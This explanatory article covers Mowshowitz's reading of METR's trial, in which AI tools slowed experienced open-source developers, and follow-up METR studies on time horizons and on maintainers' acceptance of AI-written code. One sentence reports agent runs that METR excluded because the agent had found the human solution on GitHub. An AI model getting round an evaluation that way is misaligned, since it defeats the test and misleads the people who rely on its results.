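# Zvi Mowshowitz on METR's randomized trial finding that AI slowed experienced developers

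## What METR's trial measured and found

Zvi Mowshowitz writes about artificial intelligence on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. In July 2025 he published "On METR's AI Coding RCT", about a randomized controlled trial (RCT) by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. Mowshowitz accepted the finding as real and surprising, but thought that the setting was unusually unfavorable to AI and that the participants were too new to the tools.

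### Expectations before the trial

Almost everyone expected a speedup. METR's paper on the trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), cites two earlier experiments in which AI cut the time for coding exercises by 21% and 56%. The exercises were artificial. In the 56% experiment, participants wrote a very basic JavaScript web server to pass automatic tests they could see in advance. Little software work is like that, and AI models had probably been trained on many similar programs.

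Other researchers had studied real work and found that AI increased output by 14% to 51%. They counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (code changes submitted to a project for review). AI can raise all of these counts without developers getting more done, because the code may be wordier and developers may split one change into several.

METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to forecast its result. METR gave them a detailed description of the trial and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts. On average, the economics experts predicted that AI would reduce completion time by 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%.

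### How the trial worked

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source repositories (shared stores of a project's code and its history). On average, they had five years' experience with their repository, and the repositories held 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour rather than a bonus for each finished task, because a bonus might tempt people to split tasks up or lower their standards.

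Each developer began by listing real tasks they wanted to do in their own repository, such as bugs to fix and features to add. METR asked them to break large jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed.

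Developers could use any AI tool, or none, on AI-allowed tasks, and could not use generative AI on AI-disallowed tasks. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, mainly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR supplied the subscriptions and a short live training session.

The developers usually recorded their screens as they worked. They submitted each finished change for review, made any corrections the reviewer wanted, and reported their active working time before and after the review. The measured time therefore included the corrections needed to get a change accepted.

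The developers listed their tasks before learning which ones allowed AI. Otherwise, they could have steered the tasks that suit AI into the AI-allowed group, and the two groups would have differed before work began. Fixing the list in advance also removed the incentive to count one job as three, because each task was already defined at the time of random assignment. The forecasts also predate the assignment, so METR could use them as a measure of difficulty that the condition could not have influenced.

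Task descriptions leave some freedom, so developers might have done more work on a task when they could use AI, which might explain some of the slowdown. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour on AI-allowed tasks, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks also showed less slowdown than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained it.

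### How METR arrived at 19%

METR estimated the effect with a regression on the logarithm of time:

log T = a + b × AI + d × log F + e

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 for an AI-allowed task and 0 for an AI-disallowed one, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and e is random variation. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, which suits tasks that range from minutes to hours because, in this model, AI changes every task's time by the same percentage. If two tasks have the same forecast and we ignore e, subtracting the AI-disallowed task's equation from the AI-allowed task's equation leaves only b, so the ratio of the AI-allowed time to the AI-disallowed time is exp(b).

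METR's data give a b of about 0.174. Since exp(0.174) is 1.19, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI takes 119 minutes with AI allowed, a slowdown of 19%. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reran the regression on METR's public data, reproduced the result and reported a standard error of 0.080. The 95% interval for b is then 0.174 ± 1.96 × 0.080, or 0.017 to 0.331, which is a slowdown of between 2% and 39%.

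A plain comparison of average times gives a much larger slowdown of 34%, partly because random assignment happened to put longer tasks in the AI-allowed group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the AI-disallowed tasks. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28), but it would make the AI-allowed tasks take longer on average even if AI had no effect, so the regression corrects for it.

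Becker and colleagues leave the explanation there, but it cannot be complete, because 116 is only 9% more than 106, and a 9% correction brings 34% down only to about 22%. Lijo explains the rest. The log regression compares typical tasks, while an average of minutes gives more weight to the longest ones, and the AI-allowed times were more spread out. After adjusting for the forecasts, total hours were 24% higher with AI allowed. That figure and the 19% increase for the typical task are both fair descriptions of the same 246 tasks.

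### What the developers believed and how they spent their time

The developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut their time by 24%. In an exit survey, after weeks of direct experience, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, which was four percentage points below their forecast but still about 40 points away from the measured effect.

The developers misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, but they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks where AI was allowed and 0.59 for tasks where it wasn't. They also had some sense of where AI would help. The slowdown shrank as the forecast time saving grew, and it disappeared on tasks where they had predicted a saving of a third or more.

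To see how developers spent their time, METR had people label 143 hours of screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds. After quality checks, 74 recordings remained. On AI-allowed tasks, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, about 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time. The labelers started with the shorter recordings, so these percentages may not hold for long tasks.

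The recordings also served as a check on compliance. Developers prompted no AI in 16.4% of the AI-allowed recordings and used AI in 3 of the 54 AI-disallowed ones. Both lapses make the two conditions more alike, which would tend to hide an effect of AI, so they are unlikely to explain a slowdown.

### Statistical objections

The trial had only sixteen developers, and they differed. Becker and colleagues estimate that AI slowed 75% of them. The estimates for individual developers are rough, since one completed only two tasks. For this reason, Reinhart (2025) suggests a hierarchical model in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a page that presents METR's data for statistics students. The model would give each developer their own baseline speed, and perhaps their own effect of AI.

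The uncertainty in METR's estimate depends on whether the 246 tasks count as 246 separate pieces of evidence or as something closer to 16, the number of developers. METR randomized each task, which is a reasonable basis for counting tasks separately. It also tried several methods that allow for similarity among one developer's tasks. Most gave similar intervals, and one that resampled developers gave a somewhat wider one. Lijo used a method meant for small numbers of workers and got an interval from −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes zero. I would not put much weight on whether an interval barely includes or excludes zero.

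 The estimate sits at the margin of what a trial of this size can detect.

Lijo's calculation of statistical power supports the same point. With this much noise, METR had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect only if that effect was about 25% or more. To detect a 10% effect as reliably, it would have needed about 1,350 tasks. It is also hard to tell from the data how often AI helped, because nobody did the same task twice to show how long an AI-allowed task would have taken without AI. Lijo calculates that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

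Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that the error bars meant much. The standard analysis assumes that a task's time depends on its own condition and not on the other tasks. But the developers chose the order of their tasks after learning the conditions, and people tire over a session or get better with a new tool. Recht also objected that the regression assumes AI changes everyone's times by the same percentage. He would have preferred a simple summary of the times in each condition and urged METR to release its data, which are now public.

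He has a point about the order of work. No developer reported saving the AI-disallowed tasks for their freshest hours, but METR concedes that it cannot rule this out. The complaint about a single effect is weaker, because with random assignment b still estimates an average when the true effect varies from task to task. The bare summary is the comparison that gives 34%, so it does not make AI look better.

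METR also reran its analysis with different choices about the data:

| Change to the analysis | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 19% |
| Leave out 25 early tasks that METR randomized by another method | 20% |
| Make extreme assumptions about review time for tasks that nobody had reviewed | 14% to 23% |
| Use the length of screen recordings in place of reported time, where available | 25% |
| Keep only developers who finished every task they were assigned | 21% |
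| Keep only developers who used similar editors in both conditions | 24% |

The figure from screen recordings is the most useful of these because the main result depends on times the developers reported themselves. On the same subset of tasks, their reported times give 24%. None of the checks adds developers, so they don't address the small sample.

A 2026 reanalysis on the forum LessWrong estimates how much the result might change if someone repeated the trial with other people and projects. Its model splits METR's measured effect into an average across all such trials, a deviation specific to this one, and sampling error. The usual size of the deviations can't be estimated from a single trial, so the reanalysis uses figures from collections of medical and economic trials. METR's own estimate barely changes, but the average across trials becomes very uncertain. The probability that this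 average is a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. Its 95% interval, based on the economic trials, runs from 55% less time to 193% more. Most of that width comes from the figures taken from other fields, and it is hard to say how well they apply to programming tools. Still, a second trial in early 2025 could have found a speedup without showing that METR had made a mistake.

The evidence for a gap between belief and measurement is much stronger than the evidence for a slowdown. Even at the favorable end of Lijo's interval, AI saved almost no time, yet the developers thought it had saved them 20%. METR explained in August 2025 that it had considered leading with this gap for that reason. It led with the slowdown because it trusted the measurement and because the result was in some tension with its research on the increasingly long tasks that AI agents can complete.

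### What the trial does not show

Becker and colleagues list six conclusions that their evidence does not support:

- AI does not speed up many or most software developers. METR does not claim that its participants or their repositories are typical.
- AI does not speed up people in other fields. The trial covered only software.
- AI will not soon speed up developers in this same setting. METR began a second trial in August 2025, though METR (2026) judged its data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.
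- No better way of using the existing models would produce a speedup here. Cursor drew on relatively little computation per request, and better prompting or models tuned to a particular repository might have helped.
- AI did not speed up any of these developers. METR estimates that it did speed some of them up.
- Developers with much more experience of AI tools would see no speedup. METR thought its participants used the tools competently, but considered it plausible that far more practice would change the result.

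## Mowshowitz's explanation: an unfavorable setting and inexperienced users

Mowshowitz acknowledged that the skeptics were right about the main result, calling it a "great call by the haters". He also praised METR for running a randomized trial and publishing a counterintuitive result that AI skeptics were likely to quote misleadingly.

David Rein, one of the paper's authors, had doubted that the trial was worth running because he thought AI would obviously speed developers up. In an essay on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) explained that many of its staff think AI is advancing quickly and worry that humanity is unprepared. They feared that people would take a slowdown to mean the tools were useless. But METR reasoned that its own views might be wrong, and that if it was overestimating AI, playing down the slowdown would mislead people.

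Mowshowitz offered two explanations for the slowdown. Work on open-source code that developers understand deeply is close to a worst case for AI tools, and most of these developers had little experience with tools like Cursor.

### The setting

Mowshowitz thinks AI coding tools help most when the work is unfamiliar, when the user lacks skill, or when the user can adapt the task to the tool. None of these conditions held in the trial. The developers knew their projects very well and did tasks they would have done next anyway. He was astonished that, without AI, they finished slightly sooner than they had forecast. They probably did so because the tasks were short and they knew the code.

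In the version of the paper current when Mowshowitz wrote, Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence on the other nine. A later version added a tenth unclear factor, that developers who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to join. The trial was too small to test so many factors reliably, so these ratings are only suggestive. Most of Mowshowitz's points have a rough counterpart among them:

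| Mowshowitz's point | Closest factor in METR's analysis | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Developers knew their code intimately | High familiarity with repositories | Likely |
| Projects had high standards and relied on unwritten knowledge | Low AI reliability; implicit repository context | Both likely |
| Developers split up tasks before knowing the condition | Unrepresentative tasks | Unclear |
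| Hourly pay made it tempting to let the AI run | None | Not rated |
| Developers did not run several agents at once | None | Not rated |
| Better models had since come out | Models behind the frontier | Unlikely |
| The tools were new to many users | Below-average use of AI tools | Unclear |

The evidence on familiarity best supports his first explanation, because it comes from comparisons within the trial. For the later half of the tasks, developers rated in advance how much experience they had with that type of task and how much documentation they would need. AI slowed them more on types of task they knew well and on tasks that needed little documentation. One developer, new to a feature of the version-control system Git, thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. But even the unfamiliar tasks were in the developers' own repositories, so Becker and colleagues are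 extrapolating when they suggest that AI might greatly speed up work on an unfamiliar project.

There is also good support for low AI reliability as a factor. In *Not So Fast*, an analysis that Mowshowitz recommended, Newman (2025) writes that the biggest problem was AI code that fell short of the projects' high standards. Newman and Mowshowitz both report that developers accepted 39% of Cursor's suggestions, while the figure in the published paper is under 44%. All the developers reported having to modify the AI code they accepted, and 56% often made major changes.

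Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, maintains jsdom, a project of about a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He asked Cursor's agent to write large numbers of tests. Despite many examples in neighboring folders, its tests didn't follow simple conventions, such as linking each test to the bug it covered. While he implemented part of a web standard, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that the standard did not contain, following a pattern from older rules. Denicola thought inconsistent style would matter little in a throwaway project, but in jsdom he had to keep checking the output and refining his prompts.

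The effect of splitting up the tasks is harder to judge. Developers told METR that the tasks were smaller than their usual work. Small, well-defined tasks should suit AI, but they also suit an expert working without it. Mowshowitz worried that someone who knows AI is available might divide the work differently, giving the AI the parts it does well. He recognized that setting the tasks in advance was good trial design, but it left developers less room to divide the work this way.

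Ruben Bloom, a participant who works on the code of the forum LessWrong, described a different problem with the tasks. He kept tasks out of the trial if they seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, where he thought AI might have helped more. If other developers did the same, the trial missed some of the work that suits AI best.

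Mowshowitz also suspected that hourly pay tempted developers to let the AI run while they worked less efficiently. Hourly pay could explain the slowdown only if it slowed developers more on AI-allowed tasks, and only those tasks gave them an AI to wait for. METR expected the payment scheme to have little effect beyond encouraging people to take part. Bloom, whose pay went to his employer, said that keeping it would not have motivated him to work slowly, because he had too much else to do.

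Distraction is a more plausible problem than pay. Bloom said that in his ordinary work he would look at social media while a prompt ran and stay there long after it finished. He was more careful during the trial, and Denicola said the screen recordings kept him focused too. But another developer told METR he spent time on Twitter while waiting for AI.

Running several agents at once might have made the waiting time useful. METR's rules let developers work on several tasks at once, but Denicola recalled doing one at a time. Looking back, he said he would write detailed instructions for all his AI-allowed tasks and start an agent on each. He could then review one agent's code while the others worked, and an agent that got stuck for half an hour would not delay him much. The trial provides no evidence on whether this would have been faster.

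Mowshowitz's point about older models is true but explains less. Most of the work was done in February and March 2025, and better models came out before METR published. Bloom could believe that AI had slowed him down during the trial, but found it much harder to believe that the newer models would. This is a good reason not to apply the result to later tools, but it does not explain why developers overestimated the older ones, because they had just spent weeks using those models when they estimated a 20% time saving.

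Mowshowitz judged that none of these factors seemed enough to explain the result. They show why AI might have helped very little, but a developer who found it useless could have ignored it, even on AI-allowed tasks, and finished in the usual time. The expert forecasters also knew about the difficult setting, because METR had described the repositories to them, and they still predicted large speedups.

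### Why developers kept using AI

Rein called this one of the most confusing aspects of the result and offered two explanations. The first is that developers believed AI was making them faster, so they saw no reason to stop using it. Becker and colleagues list this over-optimism among the five likely causes of the slowdown. AI often fails, and over-optimistic developers lose time by continuing to try it on tasks they could have finished by hand. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the changes and wrote the code without it.

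Quentin Anthony, the participant with the best individual result, described a similar trap. He said developers keep pressing a "magic bullet" button, hoping AI will solve the whole problem, because a rare success is so satisfying.

Rein's second explanation is that developers may trade speed for ease. Some reported that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. Denicola enjoyed the challenge of getting an agent to do repetitive work with little intervention, but did not think it was faster. After the trial, 69% of the developers continued to use Cursor. METR thought they were probably getting some real value from it, since a mistaken belief about speed seemed unlikely to explain such a high figure. If so, developers who were slower with AI were not necessarily wrong to use it.

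The trial may have encouraged developers to use AI too much. Newman reports that 176 of the 246 tasks came from developers who said they were experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible. The other 70 came from developers who said they had used AI as normal. This second group had a smaller slowdown, but AI did not speed them up either. METR rates this factor as unclear, so it may explain part of the slowdown but probably not all of it.

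### Inexperience with the tools

Mowshowitz thought the developers' inexperience with the tool was by far the strongest argument against the trial's finding, and credited Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, with first making that argument prominently and in full. Shear argued that using Cursor is a different skill from asking ChatGPT for help while programming, and that little experience carries over. Only one of the sixteen developers had used Cursor for more than about a week. Shear accused METR of hiding this by dividing less than a week into several categories, such as 1 to 10 hours and 10 to 30 hours, which made the group's experience look varied. The one developer with more experience was about 20% faster with AI. Shear concluded that the trial had measured people learning a new tool and showed almost nothing about experienced users.

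Shear's theory has an advantage over the explanations based on the setting, because it predicts a slowdown. People learning a tool often work more slowly than they would without it, and may accept the delay because they expect to improve.

Rein replied that the developers had moderate experience with AI. Seven had used large language models for more than 100 hours, seven for 10 to 100 hours and two for 1 to 10 hours. About 44% had used Cursor before, and about 19% already used it as their main editor. Shear expected experience with chatbots to help little with Cursor, while METR expected it to help much more.

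Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, answered a similar theory from the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. Rush pointed out that some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with similar or less experience of their tools, so inexperience alone could not explain why METR's result was different. This is a strong reply, although those studies mostly used older tools and either artificial tasks or different measures of output. Rush also said that before the result was known, most outside reviewers who worried about experience had asked only about prompting. The usual view was that Cursor was easy to learn for anyone who knew VSCode, the editor it is based on.

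METR's data give Shear's theory little support. Becker and colleagues looked for an effect of experience in several ways:

- Developers who had used Cursor before the trial had a similar slowdown to those who had not.
- Leaving out up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks for each developer made little difference. If people had been slow only while they learned the basics, the slowdown should have shrunk.
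- Grouping tasks by the developer's total hours with Cursor at the time showed no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours.
- Beyond 50 hours there was a speedup of roughly 25%, but it came from one developer.

After METR published, a second developer corrected an earlier report and said they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks in the group with over 50 hours of experience changes that group's estimate from a 25% speedup to about zero. This largely removes Shear's most striking evidence, though two developers are too few to show that experience makes no difference.

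Mowshowitz saw the main difficulty even without this correction. He agreed with Shear that Cursor and ChatGPT require different skills, but wrote that if the learning curve was steep, developers should have improved rapidly over 30 to 50 hours. They had not, and he considered the question unresolved.

One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that part of the confusion comes from the word "steep". Mowshowitz used it to mean that people improve quickly, while Shear seems to have meant that improving is hard. The lack of improvement over the first 50 hours is strong evidence against quick improvement and much weaker evidence against a skill that takes hundreds of hours to acquire. Rush agreed that the trial does not really address this slower kind of learning. But this version of the theory needs evidence from people with hundreds of hours of practice, and the trial had almost none.

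Hours of use may also be a poor measure of experience. Another reader argued that much of learning to use coding agents is learning to prepare a repository for them, such as by writing down its conventions. Developers had little reason to do this for a short series of timed tasks. Denicola added no such rules for jsdom because he doubted they would be worth the time, and Bloom admitted he had been too lazy to write stored instructions that would have prevented some recurring errors. This lack of preparation could explain why more hours brought no improvement, but METR did not test that explanation.

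Denicola's experience fits Shear's description, but he disagreed with the conclusion. His employer, Google, barred him from using most outside AI coding tools at work, and he had little experience with agents before the trial. Yet he found Cursor's agent mode easy to learn, and instead attributed the slowdown to the large codebase, his own expertise and the AI's unreliability. He did think developers who put more time into their tools could get better results.

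Anthony's result is more encouraging for Shear, since AI gave him a 38% speedup, which he credited to good working habits. But no developer completed more than 28 tasks, so individual estimates are very uncertain. METR's interval for Bloom, for example, ran from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup. The best of sixteen such estimates also tends to overstate the true speedup. Anthony may well have used AI better than the others, but his result isn't enough to determine how much his habits helped.

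Even a trial with very experienced AI users could be hard to interpret. Rush noted that people who rely on AI for a long time may get worse at programming without it. The measured speedup would then grow because they took longer on tasks where AI wasn't allowed, even if they were no faster with AI than before.

### Mowshowitz's verdict

Mowshowitz was "somewhat convinced" by Shear. He thought general experience with language models did not prepare people well for Cursor, although experience with other AI code editors would. His estimate of AI's effect in the normal case changed little. He still believed that AI made most coders much more productive, and that newer tools such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Code were substantially better than those in the trial.

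He still called the result a meaningful update, because it was so different from what people had expected and because the developers did not seem to be improving with practice. That apparent lack of improvement is also the main weakness in his argument that inexperience was a cause. The evidence better supports his first explanation, the unfavorable setting, at least as an account of why AI helped these developers so little. His confidence about most other coders goes beyond what the trial measured, and the developers' mistaken estimates are a reason to be wary of impressions of how much AI helps.

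Mowshowitz wanted someone to repeat the trial, ideally on other types of projects as well, with developers who had spent at least a few weeks working full time with AI coding tools. He thought they should not be too hard to find, but developers' reluctance to work without AI undermined METR's second trial.

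## How the slowdown fits with AI agents completing hour-long tasks

In March 2025, while developers were still working on the trial's tasks, METR reported that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete had grown exponentially for six years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers mainly used, had a time horizon of about one hour, meaning it could complete about half of the tasks that take humans an hour. In July METR reported that tools built on such models did not speed up work on tasks that developers expected to take nearly two hours on average. Becker, Rush and Rein worked on both studies.

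Mowshowitz addressed this tension in one line, writing that the tasks were modestly beyond what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do alone and mentioning the contrast between contractors and maintainers (long-standing contributors who know a project's code and standards). He also quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who had noted that METR's horizons compare AI with contractors, while the trial tested maintainers. METR's later work suggests that a more important problem was that agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't good enough to merge.

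### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, which takes about eight hours, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics chip. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and software scored the results. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve:

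p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel, so the agent succeeds half the time.

The horizon describes a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

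An agent that completes hour-long tasks half the time may be reliable only on much shorter ones. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%, which would put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 10 to 15 minutes. With a factor of five, the curve relating success rate to task length gives the model about a 35% chance of completing a two-hour task.

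That may not be low enough to explain a slowdown. Suppose a developer gives the whole task to an AI and does it by hand if the result is unusable. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the task takes time T by hand, and prompting, waiting and checking take time c, then the expected time with AI is c + (1 − p) × T. AI saves time whenever c is less than p × T. For a two-hour task and a 35% chance of success, AI saves time if prompting, waiting and checking take less than about 40 minutes. Tasks modestly beyond the model's range could therefore still have produced a speedup.

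The one-hour figure is rough. If METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as individuals differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, according to *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong. An hour could then be 26 minutes or well over two hours. The standard curve may also be too smooth. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. If so, an agent's success rate probably falls more between one hour and two than the standard curve implies, and 35% is somewhat too high.

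### The trend since then

Estimates of the growth rate are more reliable than estimates for individual models, because an error that affects every model in the same way doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, and suspected that progress had sped up since 2024.

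Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours by early 2026. She didn't take the number literally, since the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The best models were completing nearly every task in the suite, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding new tasks that METR estimates would take humans far longer. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little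 over threefold at the original rate.

### Contractors and maintainers

METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it timed had little or no background in the projects. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project, as the trial's developers did, might need far less time.

Wildeford's figure for the difference comes from a small experiment in the time-horizon paper. Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of METR's own repositories, recorded how long its maintainers took to fix them, and had contractors try some of the same ones. They could compare four:

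| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 | 81 | 16.2 | 76 |
| Issue 8 | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 93 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 | 69 | 13.8 | 64 |
| Issue 11 | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 88 |

Contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. On issue 8, even 113 minutes of contractor work did not produce a change that the maintainers would have merged without revision. Kwa and colleagues also ran three AI models on the repository's issues, and the models' results fit the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten files, but no model completed it in about 30 attempts.

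If the same ratios held in the trial, a task that takes a maintainer two hours would take a contractor 10 to 36 hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have about a 4% to 12% chance of completing it. The attempt would be worthwhile only if prompting, waiting and checking took less than 5 to 15 minutes, so a slowdown would be easy to understand.

But the ratios come from tasks that took maintainers 5 to 20 minutes, and they probably shrink on longer ones. In all four cases the contractor took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainer, and the ratio was smallest for the longest task. This is roughly what we would expect if contractors spend an hour or more getting to know a repository and then work at a similar speed to maintainers. One contractor had to ask what the project's data-management tool was. Kwa and colleagues similarly found, in recordings of their benchmark tasks, that people doing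 short tasks spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

If the extra time is fixed, a task that takes a maintainer two hours would take a contractor a little over three, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would complete about a quarter of such tasks. Four small issues are not enough to show whether the extra time is fixed. Longer tasks may also depend on more background knowledge, which would make the extra time grow.

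Another limitation of the experiment as a guide to the trial is that its scores don't show why a model did badly. Maintainers scored the AI's work by hand, as if reviewing a pull request, so a model could get a low score because it didn't understand the repository or because its code was untidy. To tell which, we need to know how often the code works and how often a maintainer would accept it.

### Code that passes tests but is not ready to merge

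METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 measured both on 18 issues from two of the trial's repositories, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The issues had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, or 1.3 hours on average. One required a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji.

METR gave each issue to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR then ran the tests that the human author had written for the original solution, which the agent had not seen. It excluded several runs because the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. The agent passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of 19 percentage points either way.

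The model had about a 50% success rate on hour-long benchmark tasks, so METR concluded that the core logic of these issues was no harder than that of those tasks. Treating every issue as average in length allows a rough comparison with the contractor explanation. Multiplying the average of 78 minutes by 5 to 18 gives a predicted success rate of 6% to 17%, below METR's whole interval. Adding 64 to 93 minutes gives about 30%, and making no adjustment gives 44%, both within the interval. The large multipliers therefore look wrong for issues of this length, though contractors may still have needed somewhat longer than maintainers.

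METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand. None was good enough for the project to merge without substantial further work. Only four had passed the human-written tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and one still had a fault in its core function. The 11 that failed the tests all had faults in core function, and they had the other problems about as often as the four that passed.

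An agent can fix many of these problems if someone points them out, but every pull request had at least three kinds of them. Projects such as stdlib need strict rules because hundreds of people contribute to them, and a less demanding project might have accepted some of the code. The agent was also basic. It had no examples of good work from the repository and little extra computation, so better prompting might have helped.

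This evidence favors the explanation based on high project standards over the one based on contractors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the central function, and METR's automatic scoring gives full credit for that. The developers in the trial also had to write the tests and documentation and follow the style that reviewers expected. So the same model can have a one-hour time horizon yet save a maintainer little work on a one-hour issue.

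### The time that remains unexplained

Unmergeable code can still be useful if it takes less time to repair than to write. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 pull requests mergeable, and 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. If a task takes 78 minutes by hand and the repair takes 42, AI saves time only if prompting, waiting and review take less than 36 minutes in total.

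The trial found a 19% slowdown, which would turn 78 minutes into 93. If repair took 42 of those minutes, the other steps would have to take 51. The screen recordings show far less. Developers spent about 13% of their time, or 12 of the 93 minutes, waiting for AI output, reviewing it and cleaning it up, and part of that cleanup is itself repair. They also spent some time writing prompts.

The repair estimates may be too low. METR's staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the finished human solution, which shows what is missing. A developer in the trial had no such solution and had to find the problems before fixing them. METR calls the estimates very rough, and it did not time anyone making the repairs.

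The calculation also assumes that the developer lets an agent work alone once and then fixes the result. In the trial, over-optimistic developers sometimes tried AI several times and still did the whole task by hand. Code quality explains why AI saved less time than METR's time horizons suggested, but for AI to slow developers down overall, they must also misjudge when to stop using it.

### Maintainers' verdicts on newer models

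The August study relied on METR's own reviewers and one model. In March 2026, METR published a larger study, in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The pull requests addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that takes real issues from open-source projects and scores solutions with automatic tests. Five models wrote the code, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

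Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without telling them which code came from a person. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under automatic scoring, with a standard error of 2.7 points. This is much stronger evidence of a gap than 15 pull requests could provide.

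The maintainers were lenient in some ways. METR told them to ignore missing tests, the most common fault among the working solutions in its earlier study. The changes were also small. The human versions averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. But the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks, and the agents couldn't respond to criticism as a human contributor would. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

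Newer models failed in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more cases where its code passed without properly solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from code that failed the tests to code that passed but was poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

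It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance was growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the trend was reversed. METR calls this weak evidence of slower progress. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

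In its November 2026 update, METR found a related gap in current models. Some of its new tasks call for judgment, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR's researchers would find useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, while time horizons on tasks that software can check continued to grow exponentially.

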